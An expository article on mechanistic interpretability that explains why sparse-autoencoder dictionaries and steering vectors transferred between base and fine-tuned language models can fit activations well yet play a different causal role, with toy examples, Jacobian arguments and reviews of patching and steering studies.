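# When Transferred Features Fit a New Model but Play a Different Causal Role

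## What it means to carry a direction or a dictionary into another model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. For language models, much of this work consists of finding directions, which are patterns in those numbers that go with some property of the text, such as being in French or asking for something dangerous. A researcher can use a direction to detect the property, or can shift the numbers along it and watch the model's behaviour change. A dictionary is a large collection of directions learned automatically.

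Training dictionaries can take a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used over 20% of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 to make a set for Google's Gemma 2 models. Developers keep releasing new versions of their models, so researchers often take a direction or a dictionary from one model and apply it to another. The dictionary may describe the second model's activations well, but that doesn't establish that the second model uses the described features in the same way as the first, which is much harder to check.

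### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.

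Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream $x_j$ at each position $j$ it can attend to by a value matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream at $i$. To set the weights, the head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$ for each $j$, and gives the most weight to positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

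An MLP neuron works at one position only. It takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, the output layer (the "unembedding") takes one dot product with the stream for each vocabulary token, and these scores become the next-token probabilities. Models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, but Elhage and colleagues mostly ignore this step because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling.

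Suppose an early layer adds $a\,d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is a direction of length one and $a$ is its strength. A later component with input weights $w$ receives $a\,(w \cdot d)$ from it. If $w \cdot d$ is zero, the component does not respond to $d$, and if it is negative, increasing $a$ lowers the component's input. The readout of $d$ is how all the later components weight it. This depends on their weights, so $d$ alone does not determine it. For example, in the two language models studied in *Talking Heads*, early layers wrote features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

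Because the stream is linear, one could rotate all of it, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no "privileged basis". A direction's coordinates have meaning only together with the weights around them, so there is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to use the same coordinates, even where they have learned the same things.

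### Directions, probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a model's residual stream at a fixed token position over prompts the model should refuse, and separately over harmless prompts. Its refusal direction $r$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one.

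A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from the stream. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Researchers add a steering vector to the stream during a run to change what the model does. The best vector for probing may not be the best for steering, because a probe only has to separate two sets of texts, while a steering vector has to change something that later layers respond to.

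Both methods need someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of $M$, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Lieberum and colleagues write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

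Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one latent. The latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), which detects it, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), which writes it into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. These directions can differ. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, $\sigma$ is a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged above that latent's learned threshold and sets it to zero below. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because a direction the SAE has learned may or may not match a concept that the language model represents.

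Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active latents, at a price of $\lambda$ each. Neither term depends on what the later layers do with $x$. Some dictionaries are exceptions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, gave a select few of theirs a short extra phase of training that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions, with the aim of learning latents that matter for what the model outputs.

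### Direct reuse and fitted maps

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model. If further training has not moved those weights far, the coordinates of the stream still mean roughly what they did, and a researcher can apply the old vectors unchanged (direct reuse). *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes steering vectors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and then adds the same vectors to two other models with the same architecture.

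Researchers can also keep the dictionary fixed deliberately, to isolate changes in the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four different tasks and applied the same published SAE to each resulting model. The paper correctly attributes any change in the latents to the model, since the SAE had not changed. But a change in a latent's activation doesn't show whether its effect on later layers has also changed.

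A direction or dictionary from one model usually can't be used directly in a separately trained model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the two models' streams lie in spaces with different dimensions and bases. Researchers therefore run both models on the same texts and fit a map from one stream to the other, commonly an affine map (a matrix $M$ plus an offset). Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such a map to move whole SAEs between models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A steering vector $\delta$ in the first model becomes $M\delta$ in the second. The offset drops out because a steering vector is the difference between two positions in the space. The fitted map introduces errors, so when a mapped direction fails, the cause may be either the map or the second model's readout.

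### Measuring the fit

Two measures of geometric fidelity recur throughout this literature. Cosine similarity compares the orientation of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers use it to compare a direction in one model with a direction in another, an activation with its reconstruction, or the activations of two models on the same token.

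Unexplained variance applies to reconstructions. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation over the dataset, it is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. A value of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the dataset mean for every input, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) puts it. The value can exceed 1, and with transferred dictionaries it sometimes does. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus this value.

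Published figures for explained variance are less comparable than they look. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) computes explained variance without subtracting the mean, so the denominator is $\sum \lVert x \rVert^2$. This denominator is larger whenever the mean is not zero, which gives the same reconstruction a higher score. The paper also excludes tokens whose squared norm exceeds 20 times the median. A few tokens in any text have activations ten to a hundred times longer than the rest, and because errors are squared, these tokens can dominate the total. The exclusion changed the score by less than 0.03 for most models in the study, but in Qwen3-8B the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error.

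Measured fit also depends on where in the model it is measured. The experiments in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reused a dictionary from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B on the instruction-tuned version. An early check measured the stream after an earlier block than the one the dictionary was made for, and gave an explained variance of 0.82 and a cosine of 0.90. At the correct block, the figures fell to 0.50 and 0.72, which the researchers called marginal. They relied instead on an intervention through the dictionary's features, which flipped the result in all 30 trials, so a mediocre fit does not rule out working features.

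Lieberum and colleagues point out that unexplained variance doesn't measure how an error affects the rest of the computation, so their main measure is the added loss. They replace the activation with its reconstruction during a run, let the remaining layers finish, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. This captures effects on the later layers, but only as one average for the whole dictionary over a large amount of text. If a latent is rarely active or matters for only one behaviour, its effect could change completely with little change in the average.

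### The two sides of a causal role

A direction's role in a model has an input side and an output side. The input side consists of the texts that activate the direction and the earlier layers that write it. The output side is what its activity changes in later layers and in the model's output text. For example, a direction might be active on French text and raise the probability of French words. Fine-tuning the model on English answers to questions in any language might leave the input side alone while removing most of the output side. The direction would still detect French very well, but it would be nearly useless for making the model write French.

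In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between similar internal representations and similar outputs in whole networks, and note that seemingly similar representations can still yield different outputs. Whole-network comparisons are too coarse to determine the causal role of a single direction, because two models can agree on nearly all their outputs and still use that direction differently.

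To study the output side, researchers intervene. They can add the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$, or remove it by projecting it out:

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

With $r$ of length one, the second operation leaves a vector with no component along $r$, so no later layer can read anything from that direction at that point. If adding the direction produces a behaviour, later layers can respond to it, and if removing it abolishes the behaviour, the model was relying on it in that run. Neither test is conclusive. A large $\alpha$ can push the stream to values it never takes in ordinary use, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses such interventions to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish causal mediation.

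Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version can help locate what fine-tuning changed. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a request and the base model does not. A researcher runs both on the same prompt and replaces the fine-tuned model's residual stream at a middle layer with the base model's. If the refusal disappears, it depended on something the fine-tuned lower layers wrote. If it remains, the fine-tuned upper layers can produce it from the base model's stream, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how those layers read the stream.

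### The 2024 transfer result

In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on the chat model made from it. For each of three model pairs, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the residual stream at a middle layer, and then applied each SAE to the other model. The table gives their results on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public training corpus, excluding activations with abnormally large norms.

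| Model pair | SAE from | Applied to | Active latents per token | Added loss | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base | base | 95 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | base | chat | 126 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | chat | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | base | 22 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | chat | 18 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
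| Gemma v1 2B | base | base | 39 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | chat | 219 | 6.99 | 15.99 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Measured by added loss, the base SAE did nearly as well as the chat model's own SAE in Mistral's chat model and better in Qwen's (0.24 against 0.43). But in Qwen it left much more of the variance unexplained. Even in this first experiment, then, the two SAEs ranked differently on unexplained variance, a geometric measure, than on added loss, which depends on the later layers.

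Gemma v1 2B was the exception. The transferred SAE reconstructed the activations of its chat version far worse than a constant guess would have. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference between the base and chat versions' weights.

The long activations were a smaller problem. They came from less than 1% of tokens, mostly line breaks and the marker at the start of a text, and the transferred SAEs could not reconstruct them. Training the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model largely fixed this, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train one from scratch. McDougall and colleagues on Google's interpretability team later adopted much the same method. They start their chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones and fine-tune them on the chat model's own responses.

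Later studies mostly found the same, including *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test on six models. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a base-model SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the successor to the model where transfer had failed. The SAE increased loss by nearly the same amount in the base model (0.863) and the chat model (0.886). But both increases are several times what Kissane and colleagues saw in Mistral, so the close match doesn't show that the SAE captured either model well.

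The effect of a transferred dictionary can also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, in the instruction-tuned model. The two sets of SAEs had nearly identical effects at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but their effects diverged at layer 27, the deepest layer compared.

Kissane and colleagues recognized that the similarity they found between the two residual streams raises the question of why a chat model refuses where its base model does not. The old features may now become active on different text, or they may be active on the same text while later layers respond to them differently. A good reconstruction is compatible with either possibility, so it does not establish whether the features still play the same causal role.

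## Why a good fit does not determine what a direction does

A measure of fit describes where a model's activations lie. The effect of a direction also depends on later layers, which most measures of fit leave out.

### The Jacobian of the remaining layers

Take the residual stream $h$ at some layer, and write $F(h)$ for the next-token scores that the remaining layers compute from it. Adding a small amount $a$ of a direction $d$ changes the scores by about

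$$F(h + a\,d) - F(h) \approx a\,J(h)\,d$$

where $J(h)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each score per unit change in each coordinate of $h$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the same formula to analyse steering. It is a first-order approximation, so it ignores terms in $a^2$ and higher, and it can fail near a threshold, where a small change switches a component on or off.

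Neither the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ nor cosine similarity contains $J$. Replacing the weights in every layer above the measured one with random values would leave both numbers unchanged.

Now take two models, A and B, with streams in the same coordinates. A researcher uses $d_A$ for some feature in A and $d_B$ for it in B. The difference between the two effects splits into two parts:

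$$a\,J_B d_B - a\,J_A d_A = \underbrace{a\,(J_B - J_A)\,d_A}_{\text{changed reading}} + \underbrace{a\,J_B\,(d_B - d_A)}_{\text{geometric error}}$$

With direct reuse, $d_B$ equals $d_A$ and the geometric error is zero, so to first order any difference in effect comes from changed reading. A high cosine between $d_A$ and $d_B$ (at equal lengths) means that the vectors differ little, but it does not limit changed reading. Even a small difference between the vectors can have a large effect, because $J_B$ multiplies it. Two differences of the same length can have very different effects, depending on how strongly B's later layers respond to each.

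The Jacobian $J$ can change even if the later weights do not, because it depends on the activation $h$. If fine-tuning altered only the early layers and moved the activations, the unchanged later layers could still respond differently to the same direction.

### Two models that agree until someone intervenes

A model with a two-coordinate stream is enough to show changed reading with a perfect fit. Suppose that in both A and B every text produces an activation on the line $x_2 = 1.5\,x_1$, and that each model's output is a single dot product with its readout weights:

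$$w_A = (1,\ 0) \qquad\qquad w_B = (-0.5,\ 1)$$

A's output is $x_1$. B's output is $-0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_1$, which is also $x_1$. The models therefore have the same activations and the same output on every text. Any dictionary reconstructs both equally well, and a probe for $x_1$ works perfectly in both. The table shows two interventions on one text, whose activation is $(2, 3)$.

| Activation | Output of A | Output of B |
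|---|---|---|
| $(2, 3)$, no intervention | 2 | 2 |
| $(4, 3)$, after adding 2 units of $(1, 0)$ | 4 | 1 |
| $(4, 6)$, after adding $(2, 3)$, which follows the line | 4 | 4 |

Adding 2 units of $(1, 0)$ changes the output by $+2$ in A and by $-1$ in B. A researcher who found that this direction increases the output in A would see it decrease the output in B.

The two sets of readout weights differ by $(1.5, -1)$, a vector perpendicular to the line. Adding any multiple of that vector to the weights leaves every natural output unchanged. More generally, if a model's activations fill only $k$ of the stream's $n$ dimensions, a linear readout can vary in $n - k$ dimensions without changing its output on ordinary text.

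No text produces the activation $(4, 3)$, so the two models behave the same on ordinary text. But steering can create such activations, and further training can move activations off the line. Real activations also scatter around any such line, so the difference would show up in ordinary outputs. For example, at $(2, 3.1)$, A's output is 2 and B's is 2.1. A change in how a model reads its activations should therefore leave some trace in ordinary outputs, although the trace may be very small.

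### A large feature can hide a small one

In that example the fit was perfect. Usually it is only good, and then an overall score can conceal a complete reversal of one feature. Suppose model A represents a text as $(10, 1)$ and model B represents the same text as $(10, -1)$. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 - 1 \cdot 1}{101} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

although the second feature has changed sign. If a later component reads only the second coordinate, its input goes from $1$ to $-1$. In general, reversing a component that holds a share $p$ of a vector's squared length gives a cosine of $1 - 2p$, so a feature with 1% of the squared length can reverse and still leave a cosine of 0.98.

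Subtracting the mean activation sometimes helps. If the first coordinate is 10 for every text, it disappears, and the cosine of what remains is $-1$. Subtraction doesn't help if the large feature also varies. Suppose the first coordinate is $10$ or $-10$ and the second is $1$ or $-1$, each equally often and independently. A reconstruction that gets the first coordinate right but reverses the sign of the second has an unexplained variance of $4/101$, or about 0.04. Kissane and colleagues' SAEs left between 0.21 and 0.32 unexplained even in their own models, so an error of this size would be easy to miss. A reconstruction that dropped the second feature would leave only about 0.01 unexplained.

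### What Braun, Grant and Saxe prove

These examples are artificial, so one might ask how much freedom a trained network has. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this exactly for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, with a hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, one can replace the weights by

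$$W_1 \to Q\,W_1 \qquad\qquad W_2 \to W_2\,Q^{-1}$$

The product $W_2 W_1$ and every output stay the same, but the hidden representation becomes $Q h$. Conversely, keeping $W_1$ and changing $W_2$ gives a different function on the same hidden representation, which corresponds to changed reading.

Researchers already knew about the $Q$ transformation. Braun and colleagues add a formula for all the pairs of weights that minimise the training error, including pairs that $Q$ alone does not reach, and divide these solutions into classes. If the only requirement is minimum error, the hidden representations can take almost any form. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden representations of a set of items trace the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task of placing the items in a hierarchy.

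The more restricted classes minimise the size of either the weights or the hidden activations and readout. In these classes, the representation is unique up to rotation and reflection, so the training data determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific.

Robustness to noise might be expected to push networks towards task-specific representations, but this depends on where the noise enters. Random noise in the inputs, with variance $\sigma^2$, adds

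$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert^2$$

to the expected loss, apart from a constant. Only the product of the weights appears here, so input noise gives no reason to prefer one hidden representation over another that computes the same function. The same holds for error on new data. Noise in the weights themselves is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$$

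where $X$ contains the training inputs. This depends on each layer separately, and only solutions with task-specific representations minimise it.

Even in these solutions, the hidden layer doesn't determine the readout if the networks can compute different functions. In the class with the smallest weights, if the input-output map is written as $U S V^T$, the hidden representation is $R\sqrt{S}\,V^T x$ for some rotation or reflection $R$, and the readout is $U\sqrt{S}\,R^T$. Because $U$ appears only in the readout, two networks trained on the same task with the output labels swapped can have identical hidden layers and give different answers. Robustness to weight noise ties the hidden layer to the structure of the task, but one still can't tell from the hidden layer alone which output each direction drives.

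Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. How well it fit depended mainly on which classes of solution the two networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. In another simulation, they let a network's weights drift randomly among solutions with the same outputs, and a linear decoder trained on the original hidden layer quickly stopped working. So neither a good fit nor a failed decoder proves whether two networks compute the same function.

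For nonlinear networks, no such complete description exists. Braun and colleagues instead use changes known to preserve the function of a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For example, one can scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights to match, or add neurons with no outgoing weights. They applied such changes to a two-layer network trained to classify handwritten digits, and removed the task's structure from the hidden similarities without altering any output. In a separate experiment, they optimised the hidden activations of 1,024 images until together they looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. The pattern for noise mostly carried over too, with noise in the weights harming the rescaled and expanded networks more than the original.

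These results show what is possible in small networks. Braun and colleagues deliberately constructed the strange representations, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights produced a task-specific one. They make no claim about which solutions a learning algorithm will find, and they did not study transformers. Their proof shows that similar representations do not guarantee similar function, but it does not establish how often the two differ in language models.

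### Rotating activations without changing distances

Many similarity measures are designed to ignore rotations. Klabunde and colleagues explain that rotations and reflections preserve all distances and angles between the activations for different inputs, so researchers often treat two representations as equivalent if a rotation turns one into the other. But they are not equivalent for later layers with fixed weights, because the outputs of those layers depend on the actual coordinates.

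Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) tested this in *A Step Towards Forgetting* using OLMo-1B, a small language model. They taught it to answer "red" or "blue" for each of 32 objects in one registry, then trained it on a second registry with new assignments. A single training update on the second registry raised the loss on the first by 0.29 nats. For half of the objects, they fitted a rotation from the activations after that update to those before it. They then applied the rotation to the other half during a run, changing only the last token's activation after the first layer and letting the remaining layers run as usual.

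The rotation removed most of the added loss and restored the earlier accuracy at choosing between the two answers. It outperformed its own inverse, random rotations by the same angles, and random additions of the same size. The geometry of the activations stayed essentially the same, as it must under a rotation. Surprisingly, the average squared distance to the pre-update activations increased slightly, so the recovery on these held-out objects did not depend on bringing the activations closer to their old values on average.

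This result comes from a single update, which the researchers chose because the loss rose sharply where the gradient predicted a fall. At other updates and layers in OLMo-1B, the effects ranged from partial recovery to further damage, and in the Pythia models they were much smaller. The experiment shows that orientation alone can make a large difference in a real language model, but it provides little evidence of how common this is. It also doesn't count against comparing individual directions by cosine, since that comparison detects rotation. Rotations within an SAE dictionary raise separate problems, which are better discussed with feature splitting.

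### Does representational similarity guarantee functional similarity?

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) concludes that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, which looks like the opposite of Braun and colleagues' conclusion. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input $X$ representationally similar if neither contains any information about $X$ that the other lacks, meaning that given either representation, the other has zero mutual information with $X$. The representations are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if the same holds with $Y$ in place of $X$. Representational similarity then guarantees functional similarity whenever the task's answer is a function of the input, because a representation with no extra information about the input can have no extra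 information about the answer.

The proof is sound, but "functional" has a weaker meaning here than the conclusion suggests. Almudévar and Ortega say that their definition assumes perfect task heads (readouts that extract all the available information) and that the predictions of arbitrary heads may differ. For example, if $Z_2 = -Z_1$, the two representations contain the same information and so meet the condition for every task, but a model whose later layers compute $w \cdot z$ gives opposite outputs for them. The guarantee covers what some readout could extract, while a direction's causal role depends on how the given model's readout uses it. Braun and colleagues use "function" for the map the network actually computes, so the two results do not conflict.

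Almudévar and Ortega also have a more practical version, which brings in a real readout. It keeps the second model's task head $h_2$ fixed, fits a stitcher $s$ from the first representation to the second, and measures how much worse the head performs on stitched activations:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \min_{s}\ \text{loss}\big(h_2(s(Z_1))\big) - \text{loss}\big(h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big)$$

Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other, so a good stitcher is required each way. This requirement comes closer to the question of transfer, but the stitcher can still hide a difference in how the models read their representations. If $Z_2 = -Z_1$, for example, the stitcher learns to flip the sign and the shortfall is zero.

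Restricting the stitcher would not remove the problem either, because the score is an average over natural inputs. Models A and B from the worked example agree on every natural input even without a stitcher, so their score would be perfect. Adding $(1, 0)$ would still raise one model's output and lower the other's.

Klabunde and colleagues write that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless differences in the final classification layer explain the different outputs. For a direction in the middle of a language model, all the layers above it take the place of that final layer, so the exception covers a large part of the network.

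### Steering vectors are not unique

Interventions do involve the later layers, but a successful one does not identify a unique direction. Suppose $v$ is a steering vector and $v_0$ is a vector the later layers don't respond to, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J\,(v + v_0) = J v$$

and to first order the two vectors have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath use this to prove that infinitely many different steering vectors can produce the same outputs.

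The extra component may be harmless in the first model but matter after transfer, because the second model may respond to it. The effect in model B then includes the extra term $a\,J_B v_0$. In the worked example, A's output does not depend on the second coordinate, so $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ both raise it by 1. In B, the first lowers the output by 0.5 and the second raises it by 4.5. A researcher could not learn from any steering experiment in A which of the two to transfer.

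The size of this freedom in practice is less clear. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average effect size was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible effect. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosines between the vectors ranged from $-0.54$ to $0.32$, yet the classifier scores never differed by an effect size of more than 0.27.

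There are several reasons to be cautious about these results:

- A random vector at right angles to $v$ need not satisfy $J v_0 = 0$. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the ignored directions from the variation in activations, which shows where activations lie and not what later layers respond to. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the two coincide.
- They found that Llama's activations filled only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but they used just 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model.
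- The main test added vectors of length one to steering vectors that the paper defines as unscaled averages. If the steering vectors were much longer, a small effect is unsurprising.
- When the researchers matched the lengths and compared next-token scores directly, the scores moved a lot. For truthfulness in Qwen, the added vector shifted them by a distance of 118, while the steering vector itself had shifted them by 113.

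The last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the vectors are equivalent in the model's output distribution. The experiments support the narrower claim that these classifiers often can't distinguish the texts. The algebra is also hard to apply in practice, because $J$ changes with the prompt and a component is truly free only if it has no effect on the output for any prompt. Even so, evidence that a vector steers a model does not show that every part of the vector contributes, and the parts that have no effect in one model can have an effect in another.

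### Patching can use a dormant pathway

Activation patching may seem safer, because it inserts values that the model itself produced. This holds when researchers replace a whole activation. Often, though, they want to know which direction within the activation matters, so they patch only the component along a unit vector $v$. To patch from a source text into a base text, they compute

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

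The patched activation mixes the two texts and may be one that no text would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can appear to locate a feature in a direction the model doesn't normally use. The direction combines two parts. The disconnected part varies with the feature but doesn't affect later layers. The dormant part would affect the output, but ordinary inputs never change it. When a researcher patches along the combined direction, the variation in the disconnected part moves the activation along the dormant part, which changes the output.

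Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its readout weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Normally the output depends only on the third coordinate, because the first is disconnected (its readout weight is 0) and the second is dormant (its value is always 0). Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has exactly the same effect on the output as replacing the input with 5, even though it leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

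Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that information about the order of the names passes through the residual stream, with no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. They applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to both the residual stream and that MLP. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

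| Patched part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The null-space part of a direction has no effect of its own because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. In the MLP, patching the whole activation slightly helped the model, but patching a single direction within it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its own, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. MLP activations are especially prone to the problem because the output weights map at least 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions to zero.

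In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their best argument uses the copying network. Makelov and colleagues regard the third coordinate, $(0, 0, 1)$, as an obviously faithful direction, but it has a null-space part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Without that part, the direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so the patch from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8. The test would therefore reject a direction it should accept. Wu and colleagues also note that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

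The objection to the test is correct. A drop in effect after removing the null-space part is not sufficient evidence of a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the faithful and the illusory direction. The objection to the 4.2% is weaker. Several components contribute to the choice of name, so one could matter without being able to change the answer alone, but Wu and colleagues' account does not explain why patching the whole MLP activation does nothing useful when patching one direction in it has such a large effect.

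Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this discrepancy without deciding which directions are illusory. They prove that if an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposing effect. For example, let the activation differ by $(1, 0)$ between two texts, and let the output equal the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation then does nothing, but patching along one diagonal changes the output by $0.5$, and patching along the other changes it by $-0.5$. The effect in the copying network has the same form.

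The excess comes largely from how researchers train the direction. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, which favours directions whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole activation. In tests on fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole input. Just before the output layer, this moved the learned effects from far above that target to close to it. They recommend comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. By that standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small shows some excess, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

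This reference can miss differences between two models. In the worked example, patching the whole activation from a text at $(4, 6)$ into one at $(2, 3)$ raises the output by 2 in both A and B. But the first coordinate contributes $+2$ in A and $-1$ in B, and the second contributes $0$ in A and $+3$ in B. A researcher who patches only whole activations would conclude that the models are the same, and one who patches only the second coordinate in B would overestimate its natural contribution. Testing a transferred direction therefore requires both kinds of patch in both models.

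## Later layers that weight the same direction differently

Further training can leave a direction in the residual stream unchanged but alter its effect by changing the weights that later layers apply to it. If fine-tuning changes a component's input weights from $w$ to $w'$, its input from a direction $d$ with strength $a$ changes from $a\,(w \cdot d)$ to $a\,(w' \cdot d)$. The component responds more strongly to $d$ if the ratio $(w' \cdot d)/(w \cdot d)$ is above 1, and more weakly if it is between 0 and 1. If the ratio is 0, the component no longer responds to $d$, and if it is negative, the response reverses.

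### The places where a model reads a direction

In the table, $x_i$ is the stream at the position where an attention head writes its result, $x_j$ is the stream at a position the head can attend to, and $u_t$ is the output layer's vector for vocabulary token $t$.

| Weights | Product that sets the reading | If the product falls to zero | If its sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $(W_Q\,d) \cdot (W_K\,x_j)$ | $d$ at position $i$ no longer affects where the head attends | $d$ at position $i$ turns the head away from positions it used to favour |
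| Key | $(W_Q\,x_i) \cdot (W_K\,d)$ | The head no longer favours positions that contain $d$ | The head attends less to positions that contain $d$ |
| Value and output | $W_O W_V\,d$ | The head still attends there, but moves no information about $d$ | The head writes the opposite vector |
| MLP neuron input | $w \cdot d$ | The neuron's input no longer depends on $d$ | More of $d$ lowers the neuron's input |
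| Output layer | $u_t \cdot d$ | $d$ has no direct effect on the score of token $t$ | $d$ lowers a score that it used to raise |

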